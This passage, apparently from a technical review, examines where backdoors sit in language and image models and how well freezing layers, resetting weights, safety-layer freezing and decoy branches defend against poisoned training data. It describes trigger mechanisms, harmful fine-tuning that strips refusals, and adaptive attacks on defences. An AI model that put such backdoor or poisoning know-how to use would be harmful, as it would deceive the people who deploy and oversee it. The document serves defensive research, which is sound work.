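| Embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 | 0.10 |

Ablation had not shown layers 13, 16 or 22 to be important, yet freezing the MLP in any of them roughly halved the attack success rate, as freezing layer 2 did. Validation loss barely changed. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing a block changes what training can easily learn, so the backdoor forms differently. They report one figure for each choice of layer, so differences of 0.02 may be noise. The experiment supports freezing an MLP somewhere, but gives no reason to prefer the layers that ablation identified. It also doesn't show whether freezing one MLP would do much against a strong backdoor.

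### A trigger planted in pretraining

Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, gave researchers stronger backdoors to study. Its developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. Each is a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French or German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and a program can easily check which language the model is writing. The same five researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, published three studies of these models in 2026, so the studies are not fully independent.

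Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, first looked for where the model recognises the trigger phrase. They ran English passages followed by the real trigger, then ran the same passages followed by an invented Latin phrase of the same length. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time (activation patching), and found that information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, for both languages and all three model sizes. That is roughly layers 2 to 8 of the 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model.

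They then looked at attention heads. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel, each moving different information between tokens. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that responded most to the trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. They compared the two lists $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either:

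$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Three to six of the ten heads were the same, giving an index between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with below 0.01 for lists chosen at random. In the 8B model, the heads that stood out for both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. The model therefore seems to detect the trigger early and use some of its ordinary language heads much later.

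An ablation test supported this for German, since removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. In the 8B and 24B models, removing them had no significant effect on French. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in training that French became a default. Even if that is right, the evidence for shared French heads in these two models comes only from patching.

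### From the trigger to French words

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They scored each patch by the fraction of the effect it recovered, as Hase and colleagues did for facts, but measured the effect as the gap between the scores of French and English words instead of one word's probability. They describe three stages.

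In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the last position in the text, where the model computes its next word. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered 20–25%. Shuffling the nine tokens stopped the trigger from working, but reordering its three words usually did not. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the exact reverse of the original, worked 70% of the time.

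The signal stays in the residual stream at the last position from layer 8 to layer 30. Kulumba and colleagues looked for it with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using a layer's activations. The probes classified triggered text as English in much of the middle and later network, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. But replacing the vector at the last position with one from a run without a working trigger stopped the switch to French, whichever layer they chose.

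The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into French words. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The next largest contribution, 22%, came from the attention block in layer 17, but it varied so much between prompts that the researchers could not say what the block does. An early head and the final MLP can be successive steps in the same process, so these percentages are not shares of one total.

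Some of these results are less certain than others. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as lying at right angles to the model's direction for French, but they could not confirm this geometrically. In the layers where the signal was best hidden, ordinary French did not have a stable direction either. Their test of the last position also cannot distinguish a backdoor from the model's other behavior, because the model computes every next word from that position. Damaging that position sometimes produced nonsense, and they did not measure how much this harmed ordinary French.

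The choice of comparison input also affected the results. In most experiments, Kulumba and colleagues removed the trigger by replacing its token embeddings with random noise, and restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect. When they used the embeddings of common English words, the same restoration recovered 47%. They think the noise damaged the trigger positions too badly for later heads to work normally. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31. Estimates of where a trigger forms in the early layers may therefore depend partly on how the experimenters removed it.

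### Does the trigger reuse ordinary language components?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses the model's ordinary language components, because it depends on many of the same heads as ordinary French or German. Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger's signal does not look like French at all for much of its path through the network, and that only the last layer handles it in the same way as ordinary French. The two accounts are mostly compatible. The shared French heads are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes missed the signal, so the trigger could use its own encoding in the middle of the network and ordinary components near the end.

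The two studies' findings are harder to reconcile for the late layers. Apart from the erratic block in layer 17, Kulumba and colleagues report no component between layers 8 and 30 that helped to produce French, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found heads in layers 27 and 30 to be among the most important. Neither result refutes the other, because one team compared the trigger with invented Latin and the other with noise, and the teams scored different outputs.

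Removing components that the trigger shares with ordinary French will damage the model's French. If the trigger's signal is separate in the middle layers, it might be possible to remove it there with less damage. Kulumba and colleagues left open whether the signal can be separated from ordinary French.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

The third Inria study, by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to separate the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large dictionary:

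$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j} h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $h_j$ measures how strongly it is active. Training keeps most of the $h_j$ at zero and $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. One dictionary in the study had 32,768 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. A feature may then correspond to something specific, such as the presence of the trigger, even when no single neuron does.

Antoun and colleagues tested whether each feature was a good detector and whether it was a causal handle. A good *detector* is active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 when the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the other text. A feature is a *causal handle* if setting it to zero stops the language switch on triggered prompts, or if adding its direction to a prompt without the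 trigger causes the switch.

At layer 15 of the 8B model, some features in the attention block, the MLP and the residual stream had an F1 of 1.0, but only the residual-stream features were useful for control. Adding one of them to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time, compared with at most 2% for any attention or MLP feature. Removing a selected group of residual features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For the German trigger, removal cut the rate of German from 92% to zero. None of the features added from the same set of autoencoders produced German, so features that can stop a backdoor may be unable to start it.

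The structure of the transformer probably explains the difference between detection and control. Deleting a feature from the output of one attention block or MLP leaves in place everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, while a residual feature at layer 15 acts on the sum of all the additions so far. For the same reason, control at layer 15 does not show that the weights of layer 15 produce the backdoor, because earlier layers may have produced the signal.

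Even features in the residual stream may appear too late in the network to control a backdoor. In the last layer's residual stream, the features most closely associated with the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Earlier layers had already determined the output language, so removing these features did not reduce the rate of French (71% before, 77% after), and adding them to other prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

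The best layers for removing features also differed between the two triggers, even in the same model. When Antoun and colleagues compared layers in the 1B model, removing features at layers 2 to 8 reduced triggered French by at least 80 percentage points. For German, the largest reduction was 68 points, at layer 11.

These figures are the best from a search over many settings, and the method depends heavily on knowing the trigger. In the strongest runs, about 1% of the text used to train the autoencoder contained it. When Antoun and colleagues trained other autoencoders on text without the trigger, one feature at layer 15 steered the model into French 91% of the time and another steered it into German 93% of the time. But in those runs, passing activations through the autoencoder without removing any features had already reduced how often the trigger switched the language, to 16% for French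 and zero for German, so they could not test whether removing features would stop the switch. They could test this at layer 26, where the best removals cut the rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German, but they still needed triggered prompts to choose the features.

### Resetting the layers of a fine-tuned model

The Gaperon studies changed activations while the model ran, but defenders usually want to repair a model by changing its weights, and Khilar's reset experiments are more direct evidence about those. Khilar used fine-tuning rather than pretraining to install a backdoor that made a small model agree with a user's wrong answer when a trigger phrase came before the question.

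Restoring every weight that Khilar's detection method had scanned left the ASR at 0.97, but restoring the first eight layers stopped the backdoor. The results probably differ because the scan covered only the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8, and within them only the matrices that receive a block's input. Restoring those weights left the odd-numbered layers and all the output matrices as the attacker had trained them, which was apparently enough to keep the backdoor working.

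The same redundancy would explain why restoring four neighbouring layers was not enough. The numbers of layers that worked in the three models (7, 9 and 15) are too far apart for a fixed rule. The models in the study had 24 or 32 layers, so 15 layers is about half of the network or more. Because these larger resets always started at the first layer, they do not show whether restoring a similar number of later layers would have worked as well.

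Khilar points out that the results fit those of Lasnier and colleagues, who found that trigger information forms in roughly layers 2 to 8 of a 32-layer model. The agreement is encouraging because one backdoor came from pretraining and the other from fine-tuning. But one study measured where activations carry the trigger, while the other measured which weights the backdoor depends on, and the toy network showed that these can differ.

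The evidence from resets is also narrow. Khilar's main experiments used models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, one synthetic task about capital cities and one hidden behaviour. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and many of the tests used only one or two training runs. Khilar froze the embeddings throughout, so the backdoor could not form there, although Lamparth and Reuel found embeddings important in their models. Khilar describes the resets in a few sentences and does not give the ASR at each depth.

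Different training methods may also leave backdoors at different depths. In LoRA work by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, cited by Khilar, the weights of backdoored and clean models were hard to tell apart in early layers (separability scores of 0.07 and 0.27) but easier to tell apart at layers 21 and 27 (0.74 to 0.79). Khilar's own backdoors, made with full fine-tuning, were readable in early layers. Khilar attributes the difference to the training method.

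### A backdoor in hidden reasoning steps

Some experimental models reason without writing their steps as text. They feed an internal vector back in as the next input several times before answering. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, studied a backdoor in one such model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and three hidden reasoning steps. The backdoor is very easy to detect, but it is hard to defend against by removing particular parts of the model because there is no obvious part to remove.

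A linear probe on the first hidden vector separated triggered from clean inputs perfectly. Parekh then ablated attention heads, starting with those that had the largest effect on the attack:

| Heads removed, out of 144 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% |

Removing more heads harmed ordinary performance about as much as it weakened the attack. Removing a single direction from the hidden vectors also failed, even when Parekh used the true labels to find that direction.

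Parekh contrasts the strongest head's 3-point effect with an effect of 0.90, reported in other work, for one head in a backdoor that acts through ordinary text. But Kulumba and colleagues also found no head with an effect above about 3% in an ordinary language model, although they measured recovery rather than ablation. Backdoors spread across many heads are therefore probably not unique to hidden reasoning.

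Two measurements give different depths for the backdoor in Parekh's model. The five heads with the largest effects were all in layers 5 and 6, in the middle of a 12-layer network. But the model's layer-by-layer predictions on triggered and clean inputs were nearly identical for the first half of the network, and separated at layer 8 on one reasoning task and at layer 10 on another. On the second task, applying a logit lens to each hidden vector separately still favoured the correct answer, although the model's final answer was always wrong. Parekh concludes that the backdoor depends on how the vectors relate to one another.

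The attack also changed the embedding of the trigger token, a single row in the model's first matrix that was easy to locate. Parekh suggests that a defender with a clean copy of the embeddings could look for rows that have moved unusually far. That check would find this part of the backdoor, but Khilar's experiments with frozen embeddings show that a backdoor can form without any change to the embeddings.

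### What "in the middle layers" can mean

Someone who says that a backdoor is in the middle layers may mean that those layers carry its signal. Kulumba et al. and Antoun et al. give good support for this in one model, Gaperon-8B, and for one kind of behaviour. The residual stream carries the French trigger's signal through the middle layers, and changing the right features there can stop the switch. A defender who knows the trigger and can edit activations while the model runs could use this.

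There is much weaker evidence that the *weights* of the middle layers produce the backdoor. In GPT-2 Medium, ablation showed that the important MLPs were in the first six of 24 layers. In Gaperon-8B, the largest contributions that could be identified with confidence came from early attention heads and the last MLP. Khilar had to restore weights from the first layer onwards, and only one of the three models needed a reset that reached about the middle. The heads in layers 5 and 6 of Parekh's model come closest to supporting the claim, but the attack still succeeded 63% of the time after Parekh removed ten heads.

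Lamparth and Reuel halved a weak backdoor's attack success rate by freezing the MLP in layer 13 of 24, but freezing the MLP in layer 2 or layer 22 did about as well. Since freezing almost any MLP gave this benefit, the layer 13 result is not evidence that freezing the middle layers in particular keeps a backdoor out.

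## Freezing layers while training on data that may be poisoned

A company that wants to protect a model from poisoned data by freezing layers has to predict, from the clean model, which layers the data would affect most. Researchers have tried two predictors: where the activations change most from one layer to the next, and where the model starts to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Lamparth and Reuel roughly halved a weak backdoor's success by freezing almost any MLP, so a fair test of a predictor also needs a control that freezes the same number of layers elsewhere.

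### Freezing the layers where activations shift

Liu and colleagues choose layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run $N$ texts through the clean model and record each layer's activations at the last token of every text. This gives a matrix $X_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, with one row for each text. They subtract the mean of each column to get $\tilde{X}_\ell$, then compare two layers $\ell$ and $m$:

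$$\text{CKA}(\ell, m) = \frac{\lVert \tilde{X}_\ell^\top \tilde{X}_m \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde{X}_\ell^\top \tilde{X}_\ell \rVert_F \; \lVert \tilde{X}_m^\top \tilde{X}_m \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the texts are arranged the same way relative to one another at both layers, apart from a rotation or a change of scale. If each layer had only one neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons.

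They then average each layer's similarity to its neighbours, usually two on each side ($k = 2$):

$$\delta_\ell = \frac{1}{2k} \sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j \neq 0}}^{k} \text{CKA}(\ell, \ell + j)$$

Suppose a layer has a CKA of 0.90 and 0.96 with the two layers before it, and 0.80 and 0.74 with the two after it. Its $\delta$ is then 0.85. A low $\delta$ means the activations change a lot around that layer. Liu and colleagues freeze the five layers with the lowest $\delta$.

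In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the activations shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and hardly changed after layer 15. The pattern was similar for every set of texts they tried, but differed in other models. To see whether $\delta$ predicts what fine-tuning does, they fine-tuned each model on five ordinary datasets, then restored the original weights of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much worse the model became at its new task. Restoring layers with a low $\delta$ generally did the most harm. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between $\delta$ and the resulting loss averaged −0.85. For the version of the same model without chat training, it ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, so the method may not work on a model fresh from pretraining.

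The backdoor test used three chat models fine-tuned on 107 harmful requests. Half the requests had a trigger and a harmful answer, and the rest had no trigger and a safe answer. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score for harm.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Five layers with the highest δ frozen | Five layers with the lowest δ frozen |
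|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.3% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, different trigger | 1.7% | 67.7% | 46.7% | 16.3% |

Freezing the critical layers, the ones with the lowest $\delta$, gave the best result in every row, but freezing the other five also helped. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it produced 17.3 points of the total 26-point reduction, or about two thirds. In the other rows, the share was between 41% and 72%.

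The difference between the last two columns is the benefit of choosing the right layers. It was 9 to 11 points in the first three rows and 30 in the fourth, where only the trigger had changed. Liu and colleagues give one figure per condition and tried one control set, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

Freezing these five layers could also hinder legitimate learning, because training them alone taught the model ordinary tasks almost as fast as full fine-tuning did. The layers also seem to have a general function. Removing the three leading directions from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat made the model discuss every option of a multiple-choice question instead of giving a short answer, as it had before. Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the frozen models learned a legitimate task, so a company could not tell from these results how much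 legitimate learning it would lose by freezing the layers.

The attack was not adaptive either. The poisoned examples were the same whichever layers were frozen, and training stopped after one pass through them.

### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that a chat model uses to recognise malicious requests. They put every request into the same template, which has a fixed ending, so the vector at the last position is identical for all requests when it enters the first layer. Any later difference comes from the layers.

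They compared pairs of requests at each layer $\ell$. If $n$ and $n'$ are ordinary requests, $m$ is a malicious one and $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors, the gap is

$$g_\ell = \text{average of} \left[ \angle(v^\ell_n, v^\ell_m) - \angle(v^\ell_n, v^\ell_{n'}) \right]$$

In four chat models, the gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle of the network and then levelled off. The gap did not appear in the pretrained versions of three of these models, so Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates the safety layers.

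A later result weakens this conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in three base models without safety training. The probes scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 91–94% of the time, compared with 95–98% in the safety-trained versions. Base models evidently already contain most of the information. The gap may show where a chat model starts to use that information.

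The angles gave only a rough range, so Li and colleagues refined it by multiplying the weights of some layers by a constant and counting refusals. They used 721 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169 of them. Increasing the weights of layers 9 to 14 by 15% raised this to 237, and extending the range down to layer 6 raised it to 297. Adding layer 5 reduced it to 189, so they set the safety layers at 6 to 14. The safety layers in the other models were at similar depths, for example layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

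Their defence, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains all the others. One of their tests used backdoor data without any malicious requests. Half the examples had a trigger in the question and an answer that began by agreeing to help. After fine-tuning, they gave each model 520 malicious requests and counted how many it was willing to answer:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety-related neurons frozen | Safety layers frozen |
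|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 52.5% | 51.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.3% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3% | 48.1% | 49.0% | 5.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 81.0% | 76.7% | 9.0% |

The control in the fourth column froze the same proportion of parameters, but in individual neurons that earlier work had linked to safety. It had almost no effect. Li and colleagues also report that freezing other continuous blocks of layers did not preserve refusals, whereas Liu and colleagues' control gave considerable protection. The models with frozen safety layers did about as well as the fully trained ones on the fine-tuning task and on a test of general knowledge. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues provide about how much freezing reduces performance.

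However, the percentages in this table measure how far fine-tuning weakened refusals in general, not the attack success rate of a trigger. Li and colleagues did not compare requests with and without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that freezing can protect a model's refusals from backdoor data, but not whether the model still learned to respond to the trigger.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 50, 100 or 200 malicious ones. With the safety layers frozen, the model answered 7.9%, 25.6% and 68.3% of the malicious requests, respectively, compared with 26.0%, 53.7% and 93.5% after full fine-tuning.

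### Freezing against more harmful data

Lee and colleagues tested freezing in six chat models with training data that could be entirely harmful. They studied harmful fine-tuning rather than backdoors, but in both cases a defender freezes some layers and hopes the rest cannot learn an unwanted behaviour from the examples.

To choose the layers, they restored a damaged model's original activations at one layer at a time. If $R(\ell)$ is the refusal rate after doing this at layer $\ell$, and $R_{\max}$ is the rate after doing it at the last layer, the recovery point is

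$$\ell^* = \min \{\, \ell : R(\ell) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\max} \,\}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, two sets of runs with 100 harmful examples gave different estimates of the recovery point, layer 17 and layer 15. Lee and colleagues then froze layers 0 to 17, which include both estimates and make up more than half of the network, and repeated the fine-tuning.

The refusal rate still fell from 92–96% to 0–1%, about the same as with 18 layers frozen at the other end of the network. The recovery point moved to layers 27 and 28. The other five models refused at most 4% of harmful requests after the same kind of freeze.

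Some upward movement of the recovery point was inevitable, because the frozen layers are identical in the clean and damaged models and restoring activations there changes nothing. Its distance above the frozen block is more informative. That distance was ten layers in Llama but only two in two other models. When only layers 0 to 5 were frozen in Llama, the recovery point stayed at layer 15, so freezing moved the damage only when it reached the layers where the damage would otherwise have been.

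The first, unrestricted run also changed the upper layers, but those changes alone did not stop the model from refusing, since clean activations at layer 15 restored the refusals even with the altered upper layers in place. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers enough to stop the refusals without any help from the lower ones. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the network, the total size of the weight changes fell to 0.55 times its original value, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its original value.

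Lee and colleagues also tested the safety layers published by Li and colleagues, in the same four models. After training on 100 harmful examples with those layers frozen, the models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests. Freezing an equally large block of layers elsewhere worked about as well. Lee and colleagues say the original tests of SPPFT used only backdoor or ordinary data, but those tests also included mixtures with malicious examples. The protection weakened as the mixtures included more malicious examples, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

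### Where freezing did help

Freezing worked much better when there were only a few harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B still refused, as a range over three training runs:

| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 5 harmful, 95 ordinary | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
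| 15 harmful, 85 ordinary | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35 harmful, 65 ordinary | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |
| 100 harmful | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |

The choice of layers clearly mattered in the first two rows. The model learned its ordinary task nearly as well with frozen layers as without them.

The safe number of harmful examples was about ten in Llama-3.1-8B but differed between models. With 25 examples, freezing preserved 95–98% of refusals in OLMo-2-7B but only 21–52% in Tulu-3-8B. In Yi-1.5-9B, the control protected the model almost as well as freezing the chosen layers did, so the benefit depended little on the measured depth.

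Even at 100 examples, freezing made the answers less harmful according to Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The share of answers rated unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63% in OLMo-2-13B, but only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Many of the safer answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, so the test for explicit refusals missed them. The controls showed little of this reduction in harm.

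The two OLMo models were also exceptions when Lee and colleagues froze every layer except the last. After training on 100 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of harmful requests, and Llama-Guard found no unsafe answers. OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%, and the other four models refused no more than 13%. The trainable layer's position mattered in the OLMo models too, since training only the first layer gave less protection. Freezing all but the last layer has limited use, however, because a customer's legitimate task would also have to be learned in that layer.

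### Whether the damage needs a clever attacker to move

Lee and colleagues call their test adaptive because the attacker knows which layers are frozen, but the attacker does very little with this knowledge. The restricted run used the same kind of examples and the same training objective as before, and updated only the unfrozen layers. Lee and colleagues did have to change the training objective to defeat a separate defence that repairs the weights afterwards. Ordinary training can therefore move damage to other layers without anyone planning it.

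A small invented network shows why. It has an early weight $u$ and a late weight $v$. When the trigger is present, the network adds $s = uv$ to the score of the attacker's class, and the poisoned examples train $s$ towards a target $T$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(T - uv)^2$. If the defender freezes $u$ and $v$ starts at zero, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(T - uv), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = u^2\,(T - s), \qquad s(t) = T\left(1 - e^{-u^2 t}\right)$$

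The backdoor reaches 95% of its target strength after about 3 units of training time when $u = 1$ and after about 300 when $u = 0.1$. It fails to form only when $u = 0$.

Freezing the early layer can therefore delay the backdoor by a large factor, but it prevents the backdoor only if that layer passes on no information about the trigger. This is hard to achieve in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information about each token past the frozen layers. The two-weight case is far simpler than a real network, but it fits the pattern in Lee and colleagues' results, where the same freeze prevented the backdoor with five poisoned examples but not with a hundred.

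The closest evidence for actual backdoors comes from Khilar's experiment, in which training on poisoned data still produced an ASR of 100% with the first thirteen layers frozen. Liu and colleagues got lower rates with fewer layers frozen, but this is compatible with Khilar's result because they stopped after one pass through about a hundred examples. Their results therefore cannot show whether the freeze prevented the backdoor or only slowed it. Repeating the experiment with more poisoned data and longer training would help settle this.

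A deliberate attacker still has an advantage, because they can supply more harmful examples. A freeze that works when 5% of the data is harmful is useful to a company whose customer has included some by accident, but much less useful against a customer who can raise the proportion to 15%.

### Decoupled training

In the two-weight example, the defender would like a frozen layer with $u$ close to zero. Decoupled training, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to build such layers for image classifiers. It is meant for a developer who trains from scratch on a suspect dataset and has no trusted weights to start from. It has three steps:

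1. Train the backbone, meaning all the layers before the final classifier, without using any labels. The network learns to give similar features to different crops and colourings of the same image.
2. Freeze the backbone and train only the final classifier on the labelled data.
3. Remove the labels from the examples that the classifier finds hardest to fit, then train the whole network on the remaining labels and the unlabelled images.

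The usual backdoor depends on wrong labels. For example, a picture of a dog with a small square in the corner can train a network to associate the square with aeroplanes only if the picture is labelled "aeroplane". If the backbone is trained without that label, the picture's features should be close to those of other dog pictures, and the final classifier will have difficulty fitting the false label. Freezing the backbone in the second step prevents the labels from changing the features, and the third step discards the labels that look suspicious.

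*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares decoupled training with other defences against ten attacks, using the ResNet18 image network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Decoupled training reduced the average ASR from 94.5% to 21.2%. The ASR was only 3.1% for a simple patch and 0.1% for the warping attack WaNet, but two other attacks still succeeded 73.6% and 87.1% of the time.

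Both of those attacks put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and the second and third steps have no false label to detect. That is probably part of the explanation, although decoupled training held two other attacks of this type to 1.6% and 14.9%.

The results were worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The average ASR over five attacks was 70.9%, and an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image succeeded 99.7% of the time. A backbone trained without labels can still learn the trigger, because a pattern shared by many images is itself a feature.

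Decoupled training is also slow, taking about 13 times as long as normal training in a smaller network. When none of the data was poisoned, it reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 70.1%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the method treating some examples as suspicious even in a clean dataset. These figures come from researchers proposing a competing defence, so they may understate how well decoupled training can perform.

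### Honeypots and decoy branches

Defenders can also assume that the network will learn the backdoor and try to control where it is learned. They add a small component that can learn the trigger easily, discourage the main network from learning it, and discard the component after training.

Tang and colleagues proposed a version for language models in 2023 and called it a honeypot. They attached a small classifier to the early layers of a pretrained model to absorb the backdoor, while the training loss discouraged the deeper layers from learning what the classifier had already learned. They also extended the method to images. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on a pretrained image network, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 8.8% for one trigger and 10.8% for another, with no loss of clean accuracy. They suggest that some of the backdoor survived because the early layers remain in the network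 after the defender removes the honeypot.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by building a separate branch that runs from the image directly to the final classifier. In ResNet18, this decoy has three short blocks, each with a convolutional layer and a mechanism that emphasises important parts of the image. During training, the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions from the original layers, $P_o$, and the decoy, $P_h$:

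$$P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), \qquad w_o + w_h = 1$$

The method relies on a trigger looking similar in every poisoned image. Those images therefore all push the weights in the same direction, while the effects of a real class's more varied images partly cancel out. A shallow branch like the decoy can learn the repeated pattern quickly. Zhu and colleagues found that the decoy and the main network received equally strong learning signals at the start of training. Within six passes through the data, the decoy's signal from poisoned images had become more than 20 times as strong as the main network's for a simple patch, and over 1,000 times as strong for some other attacks. The signals from clean images stayed about equal.

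This advantage is eventually lost if nothing keeps the branches apart, because the main network learns the backdoor too. Keeping the mixing weights constant does not solve the problem. With equal weights, the main network had an ASR of 0% against a patch trigger, but its clean accuracy was only 82.2% because some ordinary knowledge remained in the decoy. With $w_o = 0.9$, clean accuracy rose to 88.7%, but the ASR rose to 92.3%.

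Zhu and colleagues therefore set the weights separately for each image, according to how uncertain each branch is:

$$w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o) + E(P_h)}, \qquad E(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $E$ is low for a confident prediction. If the decoy has an entropy of 0.1 on some image and the main network has 0.9, then $w_o$ is 0.9. This weighting lets the main network learn any ordinary image that the decoy learned first, but it also lets the main network learn the poisoned ones.

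Four additional terms in the loss are meant to prevent that. One penalises similar features in the two branches, and another rewards different predictions. The other two use each branch's average features for a class from the previous pass through the data. One keeps the decoy's features close to its own average, and the other pushes each branch's features away from the other branch's average. On a poisoned image, the decoy then predicts the attacker's class, while the main network predicts a different class with high confidence.

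Zhu and colleagues compared the results after discarding the decoy with those of decoupled training:

| | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 94.5% | 75.2% | 96.2% |
| Decoupled training | 88.0% | 21.2% | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| Decoy branch | 93.4% | 0.4% | 74.4% | 0.01% |

Training the smaller network with the decoy took only about 27% longer than normal training. The decoy also worked in the prevention setting, where a model with clean pretrained weights is fine-tuned on poisoned data. It reduced the attack success rate in three image transformers from 97–98% to below 1% when a tenth of the data was poisoned.

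### How much the decoy depends on its design

Some of these impressive averages depend on using all the extra loss terms together. In the smaller network, Zhu and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and tested five attacks. Whichever term they removed, at least three attacks had an ASR above 65%.

The size of the decoy mattered as well. The table gives the ASR for two attacks with complicated triggers, WaNet and Dynamic, which varies its trigger from image to image:

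| Decoy | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (their design) | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks without the attention mechanism | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 80.4% | 65.2% |

Decoys that were too weak did not learn the trigger. The larger one learned it, but its confident predictions caused the weighting rule to send poisoned images back to the main network. Simple patches were harmless with all four designs, and decoy size made little difference in the pretrained transformer.

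Zhu and colleagues recommend a decoy in proportion to the main network and suggest adjusting it for new attacks. Adjusting it would be difficult for a defender who has never seen the attack, because they would have no triggered images to measure the ASR. Clean accuracy would be little help in choosing a design, since it was almost the same for all four.

### Attacks designed against the decoy

Zhu and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. The attacker knew the defence, the network's architecture and the clean dataset, but could not interfere with training after supplying the poisoned images. Each attack tried to break a different assumption:

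| Assumption the attack tried to break | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns poisoned images quickly | 99.99% | 0% |
| The decoy learns the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Poisoned and clean images have different features | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The second attack suppressed learning in the decoy on the attacker's own copy of the network, where the decoy's ASR was only 55.6%. But when the defender trained a new network from random weights, the decoy learned the trigger as usual. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the attacker had fitted the triggers too closely to that copy.

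This test is more demanding than the one Liu and colleagues gave their frozen layers, but it covered only CIFAR-10 and almost invisible triggers that the attacker prepared on a single copy of the network. The triggers might transfer better if the attacker could predict the network's starting weights. That would be a concern for companies that fine-tune a public model, because an attacker can download the same weights.

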